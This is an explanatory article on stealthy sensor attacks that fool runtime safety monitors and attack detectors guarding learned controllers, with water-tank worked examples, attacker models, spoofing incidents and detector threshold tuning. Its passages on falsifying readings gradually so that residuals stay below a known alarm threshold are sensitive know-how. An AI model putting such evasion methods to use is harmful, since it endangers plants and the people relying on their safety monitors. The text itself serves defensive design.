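# Stealthy sensor attacks on runtime safety monitors for learned controllers

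## How a monitored control loop works and how false readings deceive it

A control system keeps a physical quantity, such as the level in a tank or the speed of a vehicle, where its operators want it. Sensors measure the quantity, a controller turns the measurements into commands, and actuators such as valves and motors carry out the commands. A growing number of systems use a learned controller, which is a control policy, often a neural network, trained on data. Since nobody can fully predict what such a controller will do, engineers often add a runtime monitor, which checks the system during operation and raises an alarm or hands over control when trouble is near. The monitor receives information about the physical world only through readings, so an attacker who can falsify them may be able to push the system past a safety limit without triggering an alarm. Such an attack is stealthy if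 the deployed detector does not distinguish it from normal operation.

### One cycle of a water tank

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues tested attack detectors on a room-sized water treatment plant. One of its tanks had a low mark at 0.5 m and a high mark at 0.8 m, where the plant's controller closes the inlet. The tank overflowed at 1.1 m.

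Suppose a learned controller runs a tank with these levels. It has learned to fill the tank when pumping is cheap and to keep enough water in reserve, and it adjusts the inlet valve every ten seconds. With the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises 5 mm a second. The water must stay below 1.1 m, which is the safety constraint, the limit that the system's true state must not cross.

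Take a cycle that starts with the level at 0.700 m. The controller opens the valve far enough to raise the water by 2 mm a second, after allowing for what flows out. A model of the tank turns this command into a prediction, and for a tank the model is simple bookkeeping:

next level = present level + (volume in − volume out) / base area

The model predicts that the level will be 0.720 m ten seconds later, and the sensor then reports 0.723 m. The difference between the reading and the prediction, here 3 mm, is called the residual. A residual of a few millimetres is normal because sensors are noisy and models are slightly wrong. A residual of 10 cm would mean that there is a serious fault in the sensor, the valve or the model.

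Neither the predicted water level nor the measured one is certain, so the controller works from a state estimate, the best guess that the model and the readings together allow. This is usually computed with a Kalman filter, which maintains a running estimate and a figure for its uncertainty. Each cycle, the filter moves the estimate forward with the model, which adds some uncertainty, and then corrects it towards the new reading by a fraction of the residual. The fraction lies between zero and one, and is larger when the sensor is more precise relative to the model. If it is a third, the new estimate is 0.721 m, which the controller uses to issue its next command before the loop repeats. In a system with many sensors, the filter also uses known relations between quantities, so a flow reading can correct the estimate of a level.

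Two kinds of monitoring use these numbers. A safety monitor compares the estimated level with the limit and takes control away from the learned controller when the margin runs out. An attack detector looks for signs that the readings are false, commonly by testing the residuals. *Safety Envelope for Security* (Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack detector as a runtime monitor in its own right and identifies distinguishing an attack from normal sensor noise as a key difficulty in building one.

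### Why engineers guard a learned controller instead of verifying it

Instead of relying on a monitor, engineers could try to verify before deployment that the controller meets its requirements in every situation it can encounter. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, commercial aviation requires evidence of safety for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Neural controllers are often too complex for such rigorous guarantees. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that verification still has severe scaling problems with the largest models. They also report difficulty in specifying correct behaviour exactly, which a proof requires.

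There are also practical reasons to distrust a learned controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point to inputs unlike the training data, tiny malicious changes to an input that flip the network's output, and response times that vary widely because the software and chips are designed for good average speed. Running several copies of the network helps little, because copies with the same flaw fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundancy copes badly with such correlated and design-level faults, which are common in learned components.

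Runtime assurance avoids the problem by pairing the untrusted controller with a monitor and a verified fallback controller. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items, and a small verified routine checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correctly sorted whatever the fast program does, and only the simple parts need to be proved correct.

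In control, often nobody can say whether a particular command is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to check that the command leaves the system in a state the simple controller can still handle. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the envelope of a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

The standard form of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to install new control software while a system is running. It suits machine learning because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, safety verification gets no harder when the primary controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. The untrusted controller can even be a person. In May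 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, and an automatic system rolled the diving aircraft level and pulled it up. Nesti and colleagues tried the design with neural controllers on a real pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback prevented failures that the learned component would have caused.

### The safe set, the recoverable set and the trigger set

The monitor must step in before the system reaches the safety limit, because by then it is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid crashing. The theory therefore distinguishes three sets of states, each contained in the one before.

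The safe set contains every state that satisfies the safety constraint. For the tank, that is every level below 1.10 m.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still save the system. Suppose the tank's fallback closes the inlet valve and opens a drain. The valve takes 16 seconds to close. In the worst case, the water is rising at 5 mm a second when the valve starts to close, and the rise slows steadily to zero, which adds 16 × 5 / 2 = 40 mm. This calculation ignores the drain. A level of 1.05 m is recoverable because the water peaks at 1.09 m at most, and the remaining centimetre allows for ordinary errors in the estimate. A level of 1.07 m is not recoverable, even though the tank has not yet overflowed.

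The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. It must be smaller than the recoverable set because the monitor acts only once per cycle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step. The water can rise 50 mm in ten seconds, so the trigger level is 1.00 m. If the estimate is at or below 1.00 m, the learned controller can take any action until the next check. If it is above 1.00 m, the fallback takes over.

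For a vehicle, the same calculation involves speed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a rover whose fallback is to brake. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the maximum deceleration, and a state is recoverable if that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. At 2 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s², the rover needs 2 m to stop. Because the stopping distance changes with speed, a monitor that checked only the distance to the obstacle would misjudge whether some states are recoverable.

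Al-Eryani (2026) writes in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that applied work often confuses the safe set with the recoverable set. A monitor that waits for the edge of the safe set trips too late for the fallback to help. Differences in terminology make the mistake easier, since Hobbs and colleagues use "constraint set" for the safe set as defined above and "safe set" for the recoverable set. Al-Eryani adds that the fallback must have more power over the system than the controller it replaces, or it cannot undo what that controller did. For this reason, the learned controller should not be able to operate the tank's drain.

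A safety filter alters a command only when it would lead to a violation, and aims to change it as little as possible. Suppose the water is at 1.02 m, where a Simplex monitor would already have switched, and the learned controller commands a fully open valve. That would raise the level to 1.07 m, too high to recover from. The filter cuts the inflow to 3 mm a second, so the level reaches 1.05 m at most and the learned controller stays in charge. Filters can cause chattering, a rapid alternation of corrections, which is one reason why *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex for real-time systems with little computing power.

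### What a false reading does to the guarantee

All these calculations use the actual water level, but the monitor has only an estimate of it. Phan and colleagues state that they assume access to the full state of the system, and they note that reconstructing it from past observations is error-prone. Every statement of the guarantee that Al-Eryani knows of assumes that the monitor's information is either exact or subject to random errors of a known size, and neither assumption holds when an attacker falsifies the readings.

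Suppose the water in the tank is at 1.05 m but the estimate is 0.80 m. The monitor does not intervene, because 0.80 m is well inside the trigger set. A safety filter would also let the command pass, because it would calculate that ten more seconds of full inflow would bring the level to only 0.85 m. The tank overflows even though every verified component behaves exactly as its proof requires.

A reading that suddenly dropped by 25 cm would produce an enormous residual and set off any reasonable detector. Gradual falsification is more dangerous because the residual is the difference between a reading and a prediction, and the prediction starts from an estimate that earlier false readings have already lowered. If the reported level falls slightly further behind the real level in each cycle, every residual can pass for noise while the gap between the estimate and the real level widens. Urbina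 and colleagues demonstrated this on their tank with a false signal that rose more slowly than the water. The controller would not close the inlet until the reported level reached 0.8 m, so a lag of 0.3 m by then was enough to cause an overflow.

A false reading can still deceive the monitor when it is separated from the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety functions in strictly isolated parts of one computer, which protects the monitor from compromised software on the neural network's side, but a false reading enters through the sensor. A safety argument for a Simplex system must therefore cover the sensors, power, communication and timing that its parts share, and it must show that the monitor detects hazards early enough, according to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026). In the tank, the learned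 controller, the monitor and the fallback may all depend on one level gauge.

### Why a detector built for faults can miss an attacker

Residual tests come from fault detection, which looks for broken equipment such as a stuck float, a drifting gauge or a loose wire. The size of a fault does not depend on the alarm threshold. If the tank's engineer lowers the threshold from 5 cm to 2 cm, the detector catches smaller faults but also raises more false alarms. An attacker who learns of the change can still avoid detection by keeping the residual below 2 cm.

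Urbina and colleagues build their evaluation around this opponent, who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who designs a new attack whenever the defender changes any of them. Their results from another stage of the plant show how misleading ordinary testing can be. In that stage a pump doses acid to control the water's pH, and a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes. With a linear model of the process, the better of two detectors caught every attack in the first trials. An attacker who adapted to the detector then drove the pH below 5 within four minutes, unnoticed, against a defence that again used a linear model. The detection rate against such an attacker is zero by definition, whatever the threshold, so it cannot be used to compare detectors. The detector still limits how much harm the attacker can do in each cycle, because the attacker must keep the readings close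 to the model's predictions to stay hidden.

Faults also tend to occur independently. Classical fault diagnosis relies on this, as *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (2016) explains, whereas attackers may coordinate across several channels and imitate ordinary disturbances. A second gauge on the tank will reveal drift in the first because their readings will disagree, but it won't reveal an attack that changes both readings by the same amount.

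After an alarm, the operator still has to know whether a fault or an attack caused it. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) warns that mistaking an attack for a fault can lead to the wrong repair and make the damage worse. Replacing a gauge, for example, does not help if someone is changing its signal on the way to the controller. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) shows mathematically that faults and attacks are strongly entangled in the data that reach the control room, which makes them hard to tell apart there. It finds that data taken at the plant itself separate the two better. It also finds remarkably little research on detecting both at once, compared with the interest in designing attacks.

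Research on these attacks took shape around 2009 and 2010, when researchers began to ask how well fault-detection tools would work against an attacker. Liu and colleagues showed in 2009 that false measurements could pass the standard check in power-grid monitoring. Work on replay attacks, in which the attacker plays back recorded normal readings, also dates from 2009, and work on stealthy deception of water control systems dates from 2010, according to the references in *A brief overview on secure control of networked systems*. In *False data injection attacks in control systems* (2010), Mo and Sinopoli worked out when an attacker can destabilise a system with a Kalman filter without triggering its "failure detector", a term that reflects the field's roots in fault detection. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) still called for fault-detection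 methods to be improved to handle strategic and persistent attacks.

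## Listing which inputs an attacker could change

Before choosing a detector, the designer of a runtime monitor needs to know which of the monitor's inputs an attacker could change. A table with one row per input is enough if it lists everyone who can write to the input and everything that depends on it. For the tank, the table might look like this.

| Input | Who can write to it | What depends on it |
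|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Anyone who can reach the gauge, its wiring or the network that carries its signal | State estimate, learned controller, safety monitor, attack detector, fallback |
| Flow meters | Anyone who can reach the meters or the same network | Predicted level, and so every residual |
| Valve position signal | The valve's maker and whoever maintains it | Confirmation that the fallback has closed the inlet |
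| Electricity prices | An outside supplier | Learned controller only |
| Records, such as the tank's base area and the valve's closing time | Engineers, and anyone with access to their computers | Predicted level, trigger level |
| Trigger level and alarm threshold | Engineers, and anyone with access to their computers | Safety monitor, attack detector |

The electricity price is the least worrying input. A false price could make the learned controller fill the tank at the wrong time, but the monitor would still receive the real level and could intervene. The level gauge is the most worrying, because the controller and every component meant to catch its mistakes depend on it.

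Records, such as the inlet valve's closing time, belong in the table even though no sensor produces them. The trigger level of 1.00 m assumes that the valve closes in 16 seconds. If a repair crew fits a valve that takes 30 seconds and nobody updates the record, the water can rise 30 s × 5 mm/s / 2 = 75 mm while the valve closes. Water at 1.05 m when the valve starts to close would then reach 1.125 m and overflow the tank, even though every sensor reading was correct.

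Large systems need more care with the middle column, because several parties often handle a reading before it reaches the monitor. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) lists the channels of a power grid with many solar installations. The grid operator's own sensors report voltages at the substation and power flows at four switches. Data from the solar inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, arrive through a cloud service. Load forecasts with errors of about 30% substitute for missing measurements, and a set of records describes the wiring and device settings. Customers' smart meters form a separate channel.

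Xia calls the channels and records that a piece of evidence depends on its provenance. The estimated voltage at one house can have the inverter cloud in its provenance even if the house has no solar panels, because the estimator fits all the readings together. Someone who controls the cloud can therefore shift that estimate without touching any sensor near the house. Xia also points out that a malicious change to a record looks the same as a clerical error, so the middle column should include people who could make an honest mistake.

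### Rating what an attacker knows, reads and alters

Two attackers with access to the same channel can differ greatly in what they are able to do with it. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, rate attackers on three scales. Model knowledge is what the attacker knows beforehand about the plant, the controller and the detector. Disclosure resources are the sensor and command channels that the attacker can read. Disruption resources are the channels that the attacker can alter or block, along with any physical access to the plant. In their notation, the attack signal at step k is

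a_k = g(K, I_k)

where K is the model knowledge, I_k is everything the attacker has read so far, and g is the attacker's rule for turning the two into an attack. The disruption resources determine where the signal can enter the system. Well-known kinds of attack differ widely on these scales.

| Attack | Model knowledge | What the attacker reads | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Some channels | Nothing |
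| Denial of service (blocking data) | None | Nothing | Availability of some channels |
| Replay of recorded readings | None for the false readings | The channels to be replayed | The same channels, often with a physical attack alongside |
| Bias injection (adding an offset) | Limited | Nothing | Some channels |
| Zero-dynamics attack (commands whose effects cancel out in the readings) | Exact model of the plant | Nothing | Some commands |
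| Covert attack | Everything | All sensors and commands | All sensors and commands |

Eavesdropping cannot harm the plant, but it supplies the recordings for a replay. Blocked data are easy to notice, although operators may blame a poor network connection. A replay takes little effort because the attacker needs no model to produce convincing readings. But it is sure to stay hidden only if the attacker controls all the measurement channels. In the tank, a flow meter that the attacker cannot change would keep showing a strong inflow while the replayed level stood still. To avoid such contradictions, the attacker needs some knowledge of how the plant's parts are connected.

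Teixeira and colleagues staged four attacks on a laboratory process with four connected water tanks and a wireless network. They observed that most earlier research assumed an attacker with extensive knowledge and access, so many cases with less of either remained unexplored. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, report that much of the literature still assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the plant, the controller, the detector and the detection scheme. They keep this assumption as a worst-case benchmark, but accept that real attackers may know only part of this or nothing at all.

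Anand and colleagues also use the number of components an attacker must compromise as a rough guide to likelihood, with fewer components making an attack more likely. A designer can make a first estimate by counting the inputs in the table that an attacker would need to change. If falsifying one gauge is enough to deceive the tank's monitor, that attack deserves attention before any that requires falsifying a gauge and two flow meters.

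### Three attackers that a monitor may face

Al-Eryani distinguishes three attackers that discussions of runtime assurance routinely confuse. The setting is a mobile phone network where a learned controller manages the load on each cell. Some of the monitor's inputs come from reports that handsets send, and others are counters that the base station computes itself.

The truthful attacker owns some handsets and uses them to create real conditions, such as heavy traffic in one cell. Because this attacker forges nothing, the monitor receives the true load and hands control to the fallback when it should. In the tank example, the attacker runs extra water into the tank from a hose. The gauge correctly shows the rising level, and the fallback closes the inlet and opens the drain.

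Al-Eryani tested in a simulation whether the fallback could cope. The system stayed safe when the attacker's devices added up to 2 sessions per period, and failed at 5. The monitor tripped correctly even in the failed run, but the fallback did not have enough control over the network to offset so much load. Preventing this failure would require giving the fallback more control, since improving the detector would not help.

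The channel attacker can write any values to a fixed set of measurement channels, and can also influence the learned controller, perhaps through a poisoned model. Someone who alters the tank's gauge signal is one example. All of Al-Eryani's theorems concern this case, including those on the attack budget, which is the number of channels an attacker can corrupt without defeating the guarantee. The fixed set matters because an attacker who switches channels can defeat configurations that withstand one who keeps to the same ones.

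The infrastructure attacker changes the system itself, for example by taking over a base station. The monitor's model then no longer describes the real system, and none of Al-Eryani's results apply. For the tank, this attacker could reprogram the valve to ignore the fallback.

Sorting the people in the input table into these types shows which defences apply to each. A customer who draws water can only create real conditions, while a technician on the gauge's network can falsify a channel. Some cases fall in between. A base station may correctly compute an average from handset reports that an attacker has chosen, so the average can't be trusted even though it isn't forged. For such channels, Al-Eryani replaces the yes-or-no label with a limit on how far an attacker could push the reading. The limit is zero for a counter the attacker can't reach and infinite for a channel the attacker can forge.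 The reference network tolerated a push of about 0.13 on every handset-derived channel at once, on a scale where a deviation of 1 means a cell is overloaded. An operator could add these limits to the table as a fourth column, but would have to measure them, since Al-Eryani's analysis doesn't supply them for any real network.

### Why an authentic reading can be false

Engineers can protect sensor signals with message authentication. The sensor attaches a code computed with a secret key, which lets the receiver check that the message came from that sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. People who could reach only the network then drop out of the middle column of the table. However, Anand and colleagues note that cryptographic methods can add delays, which can destabilise a control loop.

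Authentication does not protect against people who can influence the sensor or its surroundings because, as Al-Eryani points out, authenticating a channel does not make its content true. An attacker who has taken over a device can usually make it sign false readings with its own key. An attacker who can get near the device may not need the key. For example, a lamp beside a thermostat warms the air around it, so the thermostat sends a correctly signed temperature that is wrong for the room.

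Airliners, for example, get their position from satellite navigation and broadcast it to air traffic control and other aircraft. Counterfeit satellite signals can make an aircraft broadcast a false position, a consequence that IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists in its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). A signature on the broadcast would prove which aircraft sent it but would not correct the position.

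Commands have the same weakness. Al-Eryani examined the security specifications for O-RAN, an open design for mobile networks, and found that they cover whether a component is authentic, authorised, confidential or intact, but not whether a control action suits the actual state of the network. An authorised application under an attacker's control can therefore issue authorised commands indefinitely.

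### What has happened outside laboratories

The best-known case of false readings in a real plant is Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010 and was presumably aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The exposed input was the process data on the plant's control network, which Stuxnet could record and manipulate. Teixeira and colleagues class one of its modes of operation as a replay combined with a physical attack. Operators, and any monitoring software that used the same data, would have received normal values while the equipment ran abnormally. Stuxnet's effect was still uncertain in 2012, when Teixeira and colleagues wrote that it "supposedly" infected and disrupted a control system.

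Satellite navigation provides far more evidence. Its signals are weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a jammer can drown them out, which crews usually notice at once. A spoofer broadcasts counterfeit signals that cause the receiver to compute a false position. According to IATA, spoofing sometimes triggers no warning in the cockpit.

The false position also reaches an airliner's terrain warning system, a safety monitor that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and sounds a "pull up" warning when the aircraft is too close to terrain. IATA lists both false and missing warnings among the possible consequences of interference. False warnings are well documented. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks airlines to report cases in which crews responded to a false terrain alert with a steep climb that they had not coordinated with air traffic control.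 The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), which EASA drew up with EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, also mentions such climbs. The plan calls for common procedures for spurious terrain alerts and is based on the assumption that interference will persist for the foreseeable future. Spoofing has thus made a safety monitor a source of danger, and a spoofer can cause this without knowing that the aircraft has one.

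The scale of spoofing is harder to establish. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), citing an article in *Aviation Week*, reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The same article estimates that the true number is about 50 times the reported one. Data from a workshop held by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency (2026), support a figure of roughly that order. In monthly counts up to May 2026, pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of detected events, so there were about 12 to 38 times as many events as reports. These counts include jamming as well as spoofing.

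Aircraft recordings avoid the problem of under-reporting, but IATA's main series counts losses of GPS signal, which successful spoofing does not necessarily cause. IATA recorded 57.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, a provisional figure, against 56.1 in 2024 and 39.9 in 2023. It is still developing a separate measure for spoofing. Reports of spoofing have risen much faster than signal losses. They were up 193% on 2023, and reports of jamming were up 67%, according to the IATA data in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. Greater awareness among crews may explain part of that rise.

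EASA looks for interference by analysing the positions that aircraft broadcast, so it doesn't have to wait for reports. Many aircraft with poor position quality in the same area suggest jamming. Two successive positions that imply a physically impossible speed suggest spoofing, and checking for them is a simple form of residual test. On 25 November 2026 the agency listed 43 airspace regions as affected in the previous seven days, with Ankara at the top. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration lacks the tools to detect spoofing as it happens and can investigate only after someone reports it, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO also attributes the 2022 interference around Dallas airport, which delayed more than 230 departures, to spoofing.

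An input can remain false after the attack ends. ICAO's workshop material includes an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% were broadcasting good position data again after leaving the affected area. About 10% still reported the lowest quality grade, which EASA defines as an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles, when they entered oceanic airspace. An input table should therefore record how a channel recovers after interference and how to tell that it has recovered.

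It is also disputed who is responsible for the interference. IATA says military forces are the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and complains that some states continue it despite requests from ICAO. It is unclear from the record whether airliners are the intended targets or merely fly through signals meant for something else.

The third case is a set of weaknesses rather than an attack. According to Xia, a 2025 study disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the solar inverters and cloud platforms of three major manufacturers that could allow someone to take over whole fleets of inverters. The exposed inputs are the measurements that inverters send to grid operators through those platforms. An attacker who took over a platform could report false output from thousands of devices over a properly authenticated connection. The disclosure establishes that this route existed,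 but it does not show that anyone used it to deceive a grid monitor. The number of vulnerabilities also does not establish how many devices remain open to attack or how much an intruder could achieve with them in practice.

### How often attackers have tuned their readings to a detector

None of these cases is confirmed to involve an attacker shaping false readings to stay below a statistical detector's threshold. Stuxnet could replay recordings, and a spoofer can mislead a terrain warning system without knowing anything about it. Anand and colleagues mention other attacks on infrastructure, including a blackout in Ukraine and a sewage discharge in Australia. Those incidents show that attacks on control systems can cause physical harm, but not that the attackers evaded a residual test. Perhaps the nearest case is an experiment on an irrigation system, cited by Teixeira and colleagues, in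 which falsified level readings concealed that water was being pumped out.

The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that stealthy sensor attacks do not occur. A successful attack raises no alarm, and investigators may attribute the damage to a fault. Even spoofing that sets off loud warnings in a cockpit mostly goes unreported. Attackers may also not have needed to tailor false readings to evade a detector, if the plants they attacked had none. Installing a detector would give them a reason to do so, and the acid-dosing trials by Urbina and colleagues showed that a knowledgeable attacker can adapt.

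The lack of cases means that nobody can estimate from past incidents how often a tuned attack will happen. Assuming that the attacker knows the model and the threshold is useful for calculating the worst damage that could go undetected, but it is a poor way to choose which input to protect first. For the tank, protecting against a replay of the gauge signal should take priority over protecting against a tuned falsification, because a replay requires less knowledge and has happened in a real plant.

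## Choosing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

The designer of an attack detector must choose how to combine the residuals into one number and how large that number may become before the alarm sounds. A lower threshold leaves an attacker less room but causes more false alarms, which people stop tolerating. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) cites a survey of 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately switched off an alarm device, 68% of whom gave too many false alarms as a reason.

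### The chi-squared detector

The most common detector in research on these attacks scores each set of readings with the chi-squared statistic:

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of residuals, one per sensor, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each residual varies in normal operation and how much the residuals vary together. With one sensor, z is the squared residual divided by the residual's variance. If the tank's level residual has a standard deviation of 3 mm, a residual of 6 mm gives z = (6/3)² = 4.

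With several sensors, the inverse covariance also accounts for residuals that normally move together, so z is larger when they move apart. Suppose the tank has two level gauges, each with a spread of 3 mm. Both residuals use the same predicted level, so a prediction error shifts them in the same direction. If their correlation is 0.8, z is 4.4 when both gauges read 6 mm too high, but 40 when one reads 6 mm too high and the other 6 mm too low.

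If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, the weighting turns the residuals into independent Gaussian numbers with a variance of one. The statistic z is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-squared distribution. With p sensors, its mean is p and its variance is 2p. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, note that the threshold can therefore depend only on the number of sensors, not on how noisy a particular plant is. They also note that false alarms are unavoidable, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

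The detector raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α. For a false-alarm rate A, meaning the share of normal readings that trigger an alarm, the threshold is

α = 2 P⁻¹(p/2, 1 − A)

where P⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularised lower incomplete gamma function. Statistics software gives the same number as a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. With two sensors, the chance that a normal reading exceeds α is e^(−α/2), so the formula becomes

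α = −2 ln A

### A threshold for two sensors

Suppose a monitor takes ten readings a second. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce a false alarm about every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. To average one a day, the rate must be one in 864,000 readings.

| False-alarm rate per reading | Threshold for two sensors | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.61 | 1 second |
| 1% | 9.21 | 10 seconds |
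| 1 in 36,000 | 21.0 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 864,000 | 27.3 | 1 day |

The average run length is the average number of normal readings before a false alarm. For the chi-squared detector, it is exactly 1/A. The time between false alarms also depends on the sampling rate. The tank is sampled only every ten seconds, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 86 false alarms a day. A threshold of 18.1 would limit them to one a day.

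In theory, cutting false alarms from 8,640 a day to one only requires tripling the threshold. The residual that triggers an alarm grows even less, because z is a squared quantity. If the two residuals are uncorrelated and one is zero, the other must reach 5.2 times its normal spread instead of 3.0 times.

### Detectors that keep a history

The chi-squared detector is memoryless, meaning it tests each set of readings on its own. A small deviation that persists for an hour gets no more weight than one that lasts a single reading. Two common alternatives add up evidence over time.

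The windowed chi-squared detector sums the latest ℓ values of z:

w_k = z_k + z_(k−1) + … + z_(k−ℓ+1)

A windowed chi-squared detector raises an alarm when w_k, the sum of the chi-squared values for the last ℓ readings, exceeds a threshold β. If those values are independent, their sum is also chi-squared, with pℓ degrees of freedom for p sensors. The threshold for a false alarm rate A is therefore β = 2 P⁻¹(pℓ/2, 1 − A), where P⁻¹ is the inverse regularized lower incomplete gamma function. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives thresholds for three sensors at a 5% false alarm rate: 7.81 for a single reading, 21.03 for a window of 4 and 179.58 for a window of 50. Per reading, these are 7.8, 5.3 and 3.6, approaching the attack-free average of 3, so a longer window leaves an attacker less room for a steady deviation. Some designs, such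 as the one in *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), average over the window instead of summing, which rescales the threshold but does not change when the alarm sounds.

Consecutive windows share all but one of their readings, so false alarms come in runs. A detector with a 50-reading window, tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate, may be quiet for a long time and then raise an alarm at many readings in a row. The average time between separate episodes is therefore longer than 1/A, where A is the false-alarm rate.

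The CUSUM detector, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead of a fixed window:

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + z_k − b)

The detector keeps a running total S. At each reading it adds z to S and subtracts a constant b, called the bias, but never lets S fall below zero. When S exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero. In normal operation z averages p, the number of sensors, so b must be larger than p. Otherwise S keeps climbing and eventually triggers a false alarm, however high τ is.

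No exact formula gives τ for a chosen false-alarm rate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* provides a numerical method that divides the range from zero to τ into small steps, uses the chi-squared distribution to calculate the probability of moving from any step to any other, and solves for the average run length. The engineer adjusts τ until the run length is 1/A. For three sensors and a 2% rate, the method gives τ = 12.3 with a bias of 3.15, and τ = 4.1 with a bias of 6. In simulations, the actual rates were 1.96% and 2.02%. The approximation was worse at a target of 25%, where the smaller bias produced an actual rate of 20%.

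CUSUM thresholds are worth checking by simulation, including published ones. Tunga and colleagues list τ = 0.86 for three sensors, a bias of 3 and a 5% false alarm rate. But with those settings any single z above 3.86 triggers an alarm, and more than a quarter of normal readings exceed that. The error does not affect their results, which did not use the threshold.

### How much difference a history makes

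The earlier monitor has two sensors and takes ten readings a second. If its residuals are uncorrelated and a calibration fault permanently shifts each one by one standard deviation, the average of z rises from 2 to 4, still far below the chi-squared threshold of 27.3. Only about one reading in 7,300 exceeds that threshold, so the alarm takes 12 minutes on average. A CUSUM detector with a bias of 2.5 needs a threshold of about 57 for one false alarm a day. After the fault, its total grows by an average of 1.5 per reading and passes 57 after about 40 readings, or four seconds.

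| Detector | Threshold | Average delay for a lasting shift of one standard deviation in both residuals | Typical delay for a jump of six standard deviations in one residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 27.3 | 12 minutes | 1 reading |
| Windowed, 50 readings | about 182 | 4 to 5 seconds | 3 readings |
| CUSUM, bias 2.5 | about 57 | 4 seconds | 2 readings |

The memoryless detector is quicker only when the deviation is large and sudden, and then only by one or two readings. At ten readings a second, that difference hardly matters. For the tank, one extra reading takes ten seconds, and the water can rise 5 cm in that time.

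A designer can also run a chi-squared and a CUSUM detector side by side. If each is set to give one false alarm every two days, the total stays at about one a day, and the chi-squared threshold rises only from 27.3 to 28.7.

The windowed detector is easier to tune than CUSUM because it has an exact threshold formula, but its designer must guess how long a deviation will last. If the window is too short, a slow deviation adds up to little within it, and if it is too long, normal readings dilute a brief deviation. CUSUM has no fixed window, but choosing its bias involves a similar tradeoff. With a bias of 2.5, a deviation that raises the average of z from 2 to 2.3 does not make the total climb steadily. Lowering the bias to 2.1 would fix this, but the designer would have to raise τ to limit false alarms, which would delay the detection of larger deviations.

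Another advantage of CUSUM is that an attacker must know the current value of its running total to exploit its limits fully. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* points out that this value never travels over the network. To calculate it, the attacker would need every reading since the detector last restarted.

### What goes wrong when the assumptions fail

All these thresholds assume Gaussian residuals with a known covariance. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) separates a residual into sensor noise and prediction error. The chi-squared formula works for any plant, however complicated, if the residual is Gaussian and the covariance includes both parts. An engineer who takes the covariance from the sensor's data sheet leaves out the prediction error and sets the threshold too low.

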